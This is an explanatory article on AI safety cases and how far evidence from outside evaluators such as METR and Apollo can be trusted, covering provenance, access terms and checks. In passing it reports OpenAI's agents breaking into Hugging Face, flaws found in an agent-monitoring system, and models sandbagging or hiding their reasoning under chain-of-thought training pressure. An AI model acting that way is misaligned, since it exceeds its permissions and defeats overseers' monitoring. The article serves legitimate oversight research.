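# Evidence in AI safety cases from outside parties whose work was not independently verified

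## Safety cases, outside evidence and what it means to verify it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the nuclear industry, the company that wants to run a plant writes the case, and a regulator must approve it before granting a licence. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been moving towards similar documents. Much of the evidence in those documents comes from outside the company, and often only the people who produced a result have looked at the data behind it.

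In a safety case, a claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. Evidence is the observable facts that support the claim, such as test results, expert judgements or records of a company's procedures. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help, and the evidence is a series of failed break-ins on a simulated network. In the argument, the developer has to explain why failure in the simulation is a good reason to expect failure on a real network. Authors sometimes omit this step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between.

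### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases developed in British heavy industry. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators had previously checked compliance with fixed rules, but now they set goals and left operators to show how they had met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham accident. The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 gives a much-cited definition of a safety case, in which the argument covers a specific application in a specific operating environment.

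Safety cases have a mixed record. Habli and colleagues concede that there is a lack of robust evidence that they work, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Outside evidence is open to the same danger, since a report from a respected body meets the paperwork requirement whether or not anyone has read it closely.

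*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how safety cases might be extended to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their version of a safety case contains arguments, evidence, objectives that define "safe enough", and a scope that sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In their illustration, the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model lacks the skills to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes a consultation with named experts and a report from external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to explain how each piece of evidence,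 including evidence from outside parties, was produced and what verification it has had.

Buhl and colleagues say third parties can supply evidence for the case, help the reviewer with particular questions (by reproducing a test, for example), or review the entire case. Reviewers in this scheme verify individual pieces of evidence "selectively". This is realistic, but it means a case that has passed review will normally still contain results that no reviewer has checked.

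The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, argue that AI developers leave out part of the engineering approach. Developers tend to justify a model at the point of release, whereas engineers build a case from first design to decommissioning. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the proof. Starting late also makes outside evidence harder to verify, because a test that a developer commissions shortly before release leaves little time for anybody to check it.

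### Risk reports and system cards

Most of the documents that AI developers publish are not called safety cases. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues observe that system cards arguably already make inability arguments, though only implicitly. A risk report is a developer's published argument about the level of risk its models pose, and it serves much of the same purpose as a safety case.

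Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report must cover the threat models (specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe), the evidence from internal and external tests, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. An earlier pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, is laid out much like a safety case, with numbered claims under its sabotage threat model.

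A safety case must establish that the system is safe enough, but in a risk report a developer may concede that the risk is significant and defend the release by its benefits. Anthropic had earlier promised something closer to a safety case. Once its models passed a set threshold, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced certain risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the company has dropped that commitment. They welcome risk reports as an advance on system cards because the reports assess overall risk, but they point out that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting. Whether a document is called a safety case or a risk report makes little difference to a reader deciding whether to believe an outside test result.

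### Who supplies the evidence

An outside party is any person or body, other than the author of the safety case, that supplies evidence for it. The main kinds are these:

- A contractor runs tests on commission. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI which outside tests it had commissioned for its model o3, OpenAI named the testing lab Pattern Labs among others.
- A vendor supplies people or data. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who conversed with Anthropic's models on its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).
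- A partner company tests a model that it did not build. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.
- A non-profit evaluator tests models without charging for it. METR, the best-known example, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but does take access and free usage from developers, as it explains in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.
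- A government institute tests models under an agreement with the developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on them that worked about half the time, an episode recounted in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).
- A reviewer assesses the argument itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an example: METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

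An external evaluator is an outside party that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety argument, so the term covers everyone on the list except the vendor. If a developer argues that only trustworthy people could reach a model without its usual filters, that argument depends on the vendor that screens its temporary workers. Such vendors are easy to overlook because they may not think of themselves as producing safety evidence.

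The label given to outside work also may not tell readers the terms on which it was done. OpenAI included METR in the list of testers it gave the Future of Life Institute, so readers can't tell from the word "commissioned" on the survey form which testers OpenAI paid.

### Four properties that people confuse

In the same survey answer, OpenAI wrote that independent outside labs "add an additional layer of validation". This treats the outside tests as a check on OpenAI's own work, and they may well be one. But calling the labs "independent" does not establish whether anyone checked their tests.

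A source is independent if it has no ties to the developer that could shape its findings. It is competent if it can run the test in question and notice when its results are misleading. Verification is a property of the result rather than the source. A result is verified if someone other than the party that produced it has checked it against the underlying data or repeated the work. Either the developer or a third party can do this, and it is useful to record which one did because the developer has a stake in the answer.

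Anthropic's policy already lists expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest as separate criteria for choosing reviewers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company set four conditions for external evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but they all describe the evaluator or its working terms, so an evaluator could meet all four and still miscount.

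An item of evidence can have one of these properties without the others. In a hypothetical example, a safety case cites an outside report that a model made 200 attempts to break into a simulated company network and succeeded three times. Each row of the table gives a different history for that report in which only one property holds.

| Property that holds | How the report came about |
|---|---|
| The source is independent | A university group with no ties to the developer ran its first test of this kind. A badly configured tool blocked many of the model's commands. Nobody else opened the logs. |
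| The source is competent | An experienced security firm, which earns most of its income from the developer, ran the test well and sent a two-page summary. The developer copied the figure into the case. |
| The developer checked the work | A start-up part-owned by the developer, new to such tests, used the badly configured tool. The developer's engineers went through all 200 logs and recounted three successes. |
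| A third party checked or repeated the work | The same start-up ran the same test, and the developer filed the report unread. A government institute later reran 50 of the attempts with the start-up's software and saw one success. |

The engineers' recount shows that the start-up counted correctly, but it does not address the faulty tool, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. The institute's rerun gives some protection against invented or freak results, but it used the same software and so had the same fault. A check covers only what its method could have caught, so the word "verified" should come with a description of what was done. The best estimate in the table probably comes from the security firm, even though nobody verified its figure and its income gives readers grounds for suspicion. Someone who knows only that "an outside party tested the model" cannot tell these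 cases apart.

### Dependence in both directions

Developers rely on outside results for skills they lack and for credibility they cannot give themselves. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated external assessments of long-horizon autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, in which outside teams used their own methods. In November 2026 the company admitted four organisations as "embedded assessors". Its announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described their work as complementing its safety cases.

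The evaluators in turn rely on the developer for the model and for statements about it that outsiders cannot test, such as what went into the training data. An evaluator may list these statements in an assurance checklist and ask the developer to confirm them. Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

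METR's review of the February risk report shows both kinds of reliance. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people initially chose an answer other than the lowest option, "unlikely", which meant under 50%. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but it knew this only from its correspondence with Anthropic and saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

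METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on other evidence, including its own test results and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report, so its agreement does not confirm the survey.

Outside evidence in a safety case can be circular. An evaluator may accept a developer's statement about the training data and base a finding on it, and the developer may then cite that finding in its safety case. The statement then appears to have two sources, although nobody has checked it.

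Repeating every outside test would take more time and access than developers and reviewers have, but leaving out every unrepeated result would discard good work along with bad. What may someone writing a safety case conclude from work that nobody has checked, and what must they tell the reader about it?

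## Recording who produced the evidence and on what terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR could publish findings about the company without a veto. Five days later METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, but Anthropic had held the right to veto that review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their engagement predated the announcement and that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

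The first task, before checking or weighing an outside result, is to record who produced it, how, with what access and under what terms. Each item needs its own provenance record, because the same evaluator can publish work done for the same developer under two sets of terms within a few weeks. A reader who knew only the evaluator's name and the publication date would probably assume that the newer terms applied.

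### What goes into the record

The record should begin with the people who did the work as well as the organisation on the cover, since a contractor may pass a job to someone else. The payer should have a separate entry that includes any payment in kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received free tokens (the units developers use to measure and sell model use) for an assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and used most of them for data analysis. This benefit is modest and easy to disclose.

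The record should also identify which version of the model the outside party tested, because developers keep changing a model between an outside test and its release. It should give the checkpoint (a saved snapshot of a model in training), the date and whether the usual safeguards were on. The review that METR published in May 2026 applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models but, according to a footnote, not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A safety case for Mythos Preview therefore could not rely on the review's conclusion.

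An evaluator's access limits what it can notice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that the investigation took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, an entry reading "transcripts reviewed" would have been true but badly misleading, because the transcripts were incomplete.

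The record should also state who chose what to test, because a developer can hide a weakness without altering any results by agreeing only to tests of other things. This choice is often shared, and the record should then state what each party decided. In one of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, for example, OpenAI picks the training run and METR sets its own priorities within it.

Whether anyone can check the result later depends on who holds the raw data and whether the data survive. For a test of an AI model, the raw data are mainly transcripts, logs and the code that scored the answers. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers may leave with none of these.

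The record should also list who could edit, delay or veto publication. Suppose a developer commissions ten outside tests, three go badly and it blocks those three reports. Readers then see only seven favourable reports, all of which may be accurate. Delay can have much the same effect, since a warning published after a model's release comes too late to influence the release decision. Redaction does less damage if the evaluator may say that it happened and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. METR opens its reports with a statement on this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that nothing important to the conclusions was missing beyond what the report noted.

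The last entry describes any checks and names whoever did them. If the author does not know something, the entry should be "not known", because a blank looks like an oversight and nobody follows it up.

The entries below show how such a record might look for a pilot at OpenAI, and draw on CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood looked for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several.

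| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Producer | METR and Redwood Research, one researcher each |
| Payer | METR accepts no payment for risk assessments; Redwood's terms not known |
| Version tested | The monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July; OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
| Who chose the questions | Not known |
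| Raw data | The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises; OpenAI has a 61-page report and the public has a broad summary |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Checks | OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards; the evaluators had not verified this |

A safety case could summarize all this by saying that outside evaluators tested the monitoring system and OpenAI fixed the problems they found. The evaluators' work supports only the claim about testing. The claim about the fixes is OpenAI's own, and it concerns a system that had already changed since the test.

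### How safety engineers judge a supplier's statement

Engineers in older industries have the same difficulty when they buy a valve or a control unit that comes with a certificate. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, a British group supported by the Institution of Engineering and Technology and three other professional bodies, wrote guidance for them called *Assessment of Safety-Related Compliance Claims (SRCC)* (2014). It covers any documented claim about the safety of a product, system or organisation that an assessment supports, from an informal letter to a certificate from an accredited body. Engineers accept these claims to avoid going through all the issuer's evidence again, and the guidance is about scrutinising the claim itself without re-examining that evidence.

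The assessor considers how independent the issuer is from the designer and whether anybody has evaluated the issuer's competence. A good claim is also complete against its stated requirements, traceable to its evidence, valid (genuine, unaltered and in date) and relevant to the buyer's intended use of the product. To judge relevance, the working group distinguishes the item the issuer assessed from the item the buyer will install, and asks for a new evaluation whenever the application changes. In an AI safety case, the item assessed might be a checkpoint from March and the item installed might be the model that customers get in May.

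The working group tells assessors to write down their criteria before they look at any particular claim, which leaves less room for exceptions. AI developers would benefit from doing the same, because otherwise they decide what counts as an adequate outside test when they already have a favourable one. The group doubts that assessors can calibrate a degree of trust, but thinks they can rank the properties of a claim that can be checked.

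When an assessor lacks the expertise to judge a claim, the guidance has them record "not verified" against that aspect and set a minimum standard for the issuer, such as accepting claims only from accredited bodies. Accreditation means that a national authority has confirmed a certifier's competence in a defined field. This fallback is hardly available for frontier AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reported that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with employee-like access, should see or how they should report. Without such standards, an accrediting body would have little to measure these evaluators against.

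The working group's assessor receives a finished claim, whereas Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, begin before the supplier has prepared its evidence. They developed it at the University of York for a complex defence project with many software suppliers. On similar earlier projects, the firm that assembled the platform often had to do expensive extra work because suppliers said their software was safe without demonstrating it, or did not understand how it could contribute to an accident.

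Under the York framework, each supplier learns early on which hazards its software could contribute to, and how critical each contribution is on a four-level scale. The supplier must then explain how the software's contribution to those hazards is controlled (the risk argument) and why the evidence for that argument is good enough (the confidence argument). The same five principles govern the risk argument at every level, and one of them requires the supplier to demonstrate that the software satisfies its safety requirements. The required confidence rises with criticality. If a contribution is of low criticality, the remaining uncertainty could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, provided the breach is not expected in normal operation, but no uncertainty may remain if the contribution is critical.

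Every item of evidence must also be trustworthy enough for its level. Hawkins and Kelly judge trustworthiness by independence, personnel, methodology, audit and review, and tools. They also describe the weaknesses of different kinds of evidence. For example, a review can only reveal errors in what somebody has documented, and that limit applies to a review based only on a developer's own risk report.

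AI developers cannot meet the top York level, because testing cannot prove that a language model will never do a certain thing. They could still follow the same order of work and tell an evaluator before the test which claim the result will support and how much of the safety case depends on it. But an evaluator who knows which answer the developer needs may be biased towards it, so the record should include what the evaluator knew beforehand.

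### Degrees of independence

Two widely used engineering standards call for assessors to be more independent as the danger grows. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 according to how reliably they must work. At level 1, the assessor can be an independent person, someone without direct responsibility for the work under assessment. Level 2 calls for an independent person or an independent department, and level 3 for an independent department or an independent organisation, which has separate management and resources. At both levels, the stricter option applies when the design is novel or complex, or when the company has little experience with anything similar. Level 4 always calls for an independent organisation.

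ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, uses grades A to D. A functional safety assessment is the overall judgement on whether the product has achieved safety. Grade A does not need one. For grade B, the standard recommends an assessment by someone other than the person who did the work. For grade C, the assessor must come from another team and report to a different superior. For grade D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

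A carmaker's own employee can therefore assess its most safety-critical systems, if that employee is independent enough of the people who built them. A testing firm that the manufacturer hires can also count as an independent organisation under IEC 61508. Both scales measure the assessor's separation from the work and take little account of payment, which is another reason to record the payer separately. Frontier AI's novelty alone would place it under the stricter options in IEC 61508.

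### The terms of the 2026 agreements

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic for the review it published in May 2026. A small METR team received an unpublished supplement to the risk report, including Anthropic's internal review of it. Anthropic saw METR's list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. This offered some protection against a veto, since people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

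METR wrote two versions of its review. The updated one leaves out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to revise the passages they addressed. Anyone who cites "METR's review" in a safety case needs to state which version they mean and whether Anthropic made the revisions.

The October arrangement went much further. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez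 Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it must also make it harder for METR to check that work internally.

Evidence could still be withheld from the public after the loss of the veto. In early November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after more than eleven weeks on site and about fifteen interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), describes a right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's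 findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Where an announcement and an evaluator's own statement differ, the record should follow the statement attached to the item.

Among Anthropic's evaluators, METR has the best terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to test models and their safeguards, but many details were still undecided when Anthropic announced the partnership in September.

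OpenAI signed its four agreements in November. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four agreed claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions, but they can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

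METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will instead help to monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. By the logic of IEC 61508, somebody who helps to debug a training run has taken part in it and should not count as its independent assessor.

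| Work | Access | Payment | Redaction | Delay or veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement and written answers | None | Sensitive information; METR could disclose it; none made | Anthropic could veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | None, but free tokens | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | No veto; delay not known |
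| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Not known | Not known | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access planned, details open | Anthropic pays | Open | Open; Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Not known | Confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request delay |
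| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | None, by METR's usual policy | Confidential information | OpenAI can request delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Not known | Confidential information | OpenAI can request delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not known | Confidential information | OpenAI can request delay |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics thought the agreements fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these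 relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

### Dependence on the developer

All these arrangements exist because a developer agreed to them. Critics argue that an evaluator who relies on the developer for access, money or the next invitation has a reason to go easy on it, whatever the contract says about editorial freedom. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators enjoy privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". The Indian Express report gives this worry some support, citing two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The parties had also discussed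 barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave an evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

Anthropic disputed that description of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it kept approval rights over newer evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship. This is understandable from the company's side, but it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators with the shortest record, whose work outsiders find hardest to judge. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

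Anthropic concedes much of the objection to its paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Yet the criteria for independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, include having no financial dependence on the company under evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so unlike a non-profit, it has a commercial interest in the technology's reputation.

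Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that some critics compare private AI evaluators to accounting firms with conflicts of interest and conclude that only state regulation will do. Anthropic prefers to compare them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The obvious difference is that Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas a regulator sends the bank examiner.

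METR responds to the objection by refusing money from developers and relying on donations and grants, including some from public bodies. It also undertakes to describe the limits of its access openly. Its experience after the Hugging Face attack suggests that these measures answer only part of the objection. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents.

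A public letter from September is the most telling evidence for the critics' case because it comes from evaluators themselves. About 200 researchers signed it, calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Pooled funding would remove the pressure that comes from developers paying evaluators' fees. But developers would still decide who gets access, so even an unpaid evaluator would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

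## Checking what can be checked

Once the people writing a safety case know where an outside result came from, the next step is to check as much of it as time and access allow. Anyone can read a report's account of its method in an afternoon, but repeating the test from scratch may take as long as the original work and usually requires the developer's cooperation. It makes sense to start with the quicker checks, because they are sometimes enough and otherwise help to show which of the more demanding checks would be worth doing.

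In the hypothetical outside report discussed earlier, a model tried 200 times to break into a simulated company network and succeeded three times. Suppose a badly configured tool blocked many of the model's commands and the testers did not notice. The table lists eight checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it might reveal in this example | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
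| Reading the method | The testers used an old version of the model or gave it very little time | The faulty tool, unless the testers described their setup in detail |
| Assurance checklist | The developer has better break-in tools and never gave them to the testers | Anything the developer does not know or does not want to admit |
| Separate interviews with staff | An engineer remembers seeing blocked commands | Problems that none of the interviewees noticed |
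| Inspecting transcripts and raw data | Error messages after the blocked commands | Attempts that are missing from the files |
| Re-scoring | A fourth success that the testers failed to count | The faulty tool, because the scorer works from the same attempts |
| Re-running the test | Three successes was an unusually low or high result | The faulty tool, which blocks the same commands again |
| Full replication | A much higher success rate with new software and a new network | Differences between any simulated network and a real one |
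| Lasting access inside the company | Other, less favourable tests that the developer left out | Skilful concealment, and whatever nobody had time to examine |

A check that takes more work does not always include the easier ones. Re-running this test with the same software would miss a fault that a reader of the transcripts might spot within minutes. Which check is easier can also vary from case to case, since re-scoring good logs may take less work than arranging an interview.

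Careful readers can find some weaknesses in a safety case without special access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and an informed reader of Anthropic's public report could have raised some of the same objections. For example, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) as a sign that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, and METR replied that this was barely any evidence of unreliability. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the complexity of certain kinds of sabotage.

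### Assurance checklists

METR introduced its assurance checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer says whether it can confirm each assumption on the list and briefly explains each answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

METR sent Anthropic a similar checklist for the sabotage review and published the items but not the answers. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. If it had, the tests might understate what the model could do once somebody reversed the change. Another was that METR's access was good enough to obtain roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen.

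A third assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR searches this text for signs of cheating or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it wanted confirmation that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model during training for writing about deception, scheming and similar behaviour. A model trained under such penalties might have learned to leave that reasoning out, and a transcript with no signs of cheating or sandbagging would then be weak evidence that neither had occurred.

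Several items cover only what the developer knows, for example that there are no known reasons to think the test results particularly misleading. A developer can honestly confirm this without ever having looked for such reasons. METR's item on sandbagging is better because the developer must confirm both that nobody has observed the behaviour and that it ran monitoring that should have detected sandbagging. Other evaluators would do well to write their items this way.

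Developers also need to update their answers as models change. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key items from a questionnaire METR had used in an earlier pilot. Some of METR's questions have also become more specific, which makes them harder to answer with a bare confirmation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about particular parts of its report.

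### What METR's questions turned up in 2025

METR's review of the pilot sabotage report is a good test of how much a reviewer can check by asking questions. The review began on 20 August 2025, and the published version is dated 28 October. In that time METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, samples of data from earlier alignment tests and the completed checklist. METR then asked for more detail on five matters, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

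One of the five was training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic had first indicated in its checklist answers that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because one of Anthropic's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model under such pressure might have misaligned goals without writing about them. It recorded this as a significant issue but still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited.

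Anthropic found the mistake itself after METR asked a follow-up question, which took METR almost no effort. But the check worked only because Anthropic was willing to look again and report an answer that weakened its own case. If Anthropic had repeated that the pressure was negligible, METR would probably have had no way to contradict it. A confirmation on a checklist therefore deserves less weight than an answer the developer has had to support with details.

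On another of the five matters, METR got answers it could not check. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over earlier models, based partly on estimates of effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic shared its estimates and later explained more of the method, but METR could not directly verify that the estimates were accurate. The public version of the report omits the figures, so its readers know only that METR saw them and considered them important. That is some reassurance about how Anthropic used the estimates, but it is not evidence that Anthropic calculated them correctly.

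METR also tried to test the checklist answers by requesting structured interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By publication, about ten weeks after the review began, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because one employee may know only part of what happened in training, and volunteers may differ from other employees.

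METR had separately asked Anthropic to give its employees access to the checklist so that they could review the company's answers. Sharing the checklist and interviewing employees are both sensible safeguards, but employees who have read the answers can no longer give interviews uninfluenced by them. An evaluator who wants both should probably do the interviews first.

Anthropic also corrected much of its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, whereas the published one lists three and nine, some of them new. METR was right to publish the earlier count, because it gives readers some idea of how many problems to expect in a risk report that no outsider has reviewed.

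### A survey with a missing answer

METR's 2026 review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report concerned a much simpler piece of evidence, the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's argument relied mostly on the survey because its tests could no longer rule out the capability. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

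A reader could have found part of the problem by comparing two public documents. The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five answers were not initially the lowest option, whereas the risk report gave only the result after Anthropic's follow-ups. The missing answer was revealed only in correspondence. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted this person as a "no". METR proposed saying, more accurately, that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

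The miscount affected a single answer, and METR had more serious objections. Even sixteen genuine answers of "unlikely" would have been compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50%, but Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%. It also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough, because a model that carried out all the experiments under human direction could still speed up AI progress dramatically.

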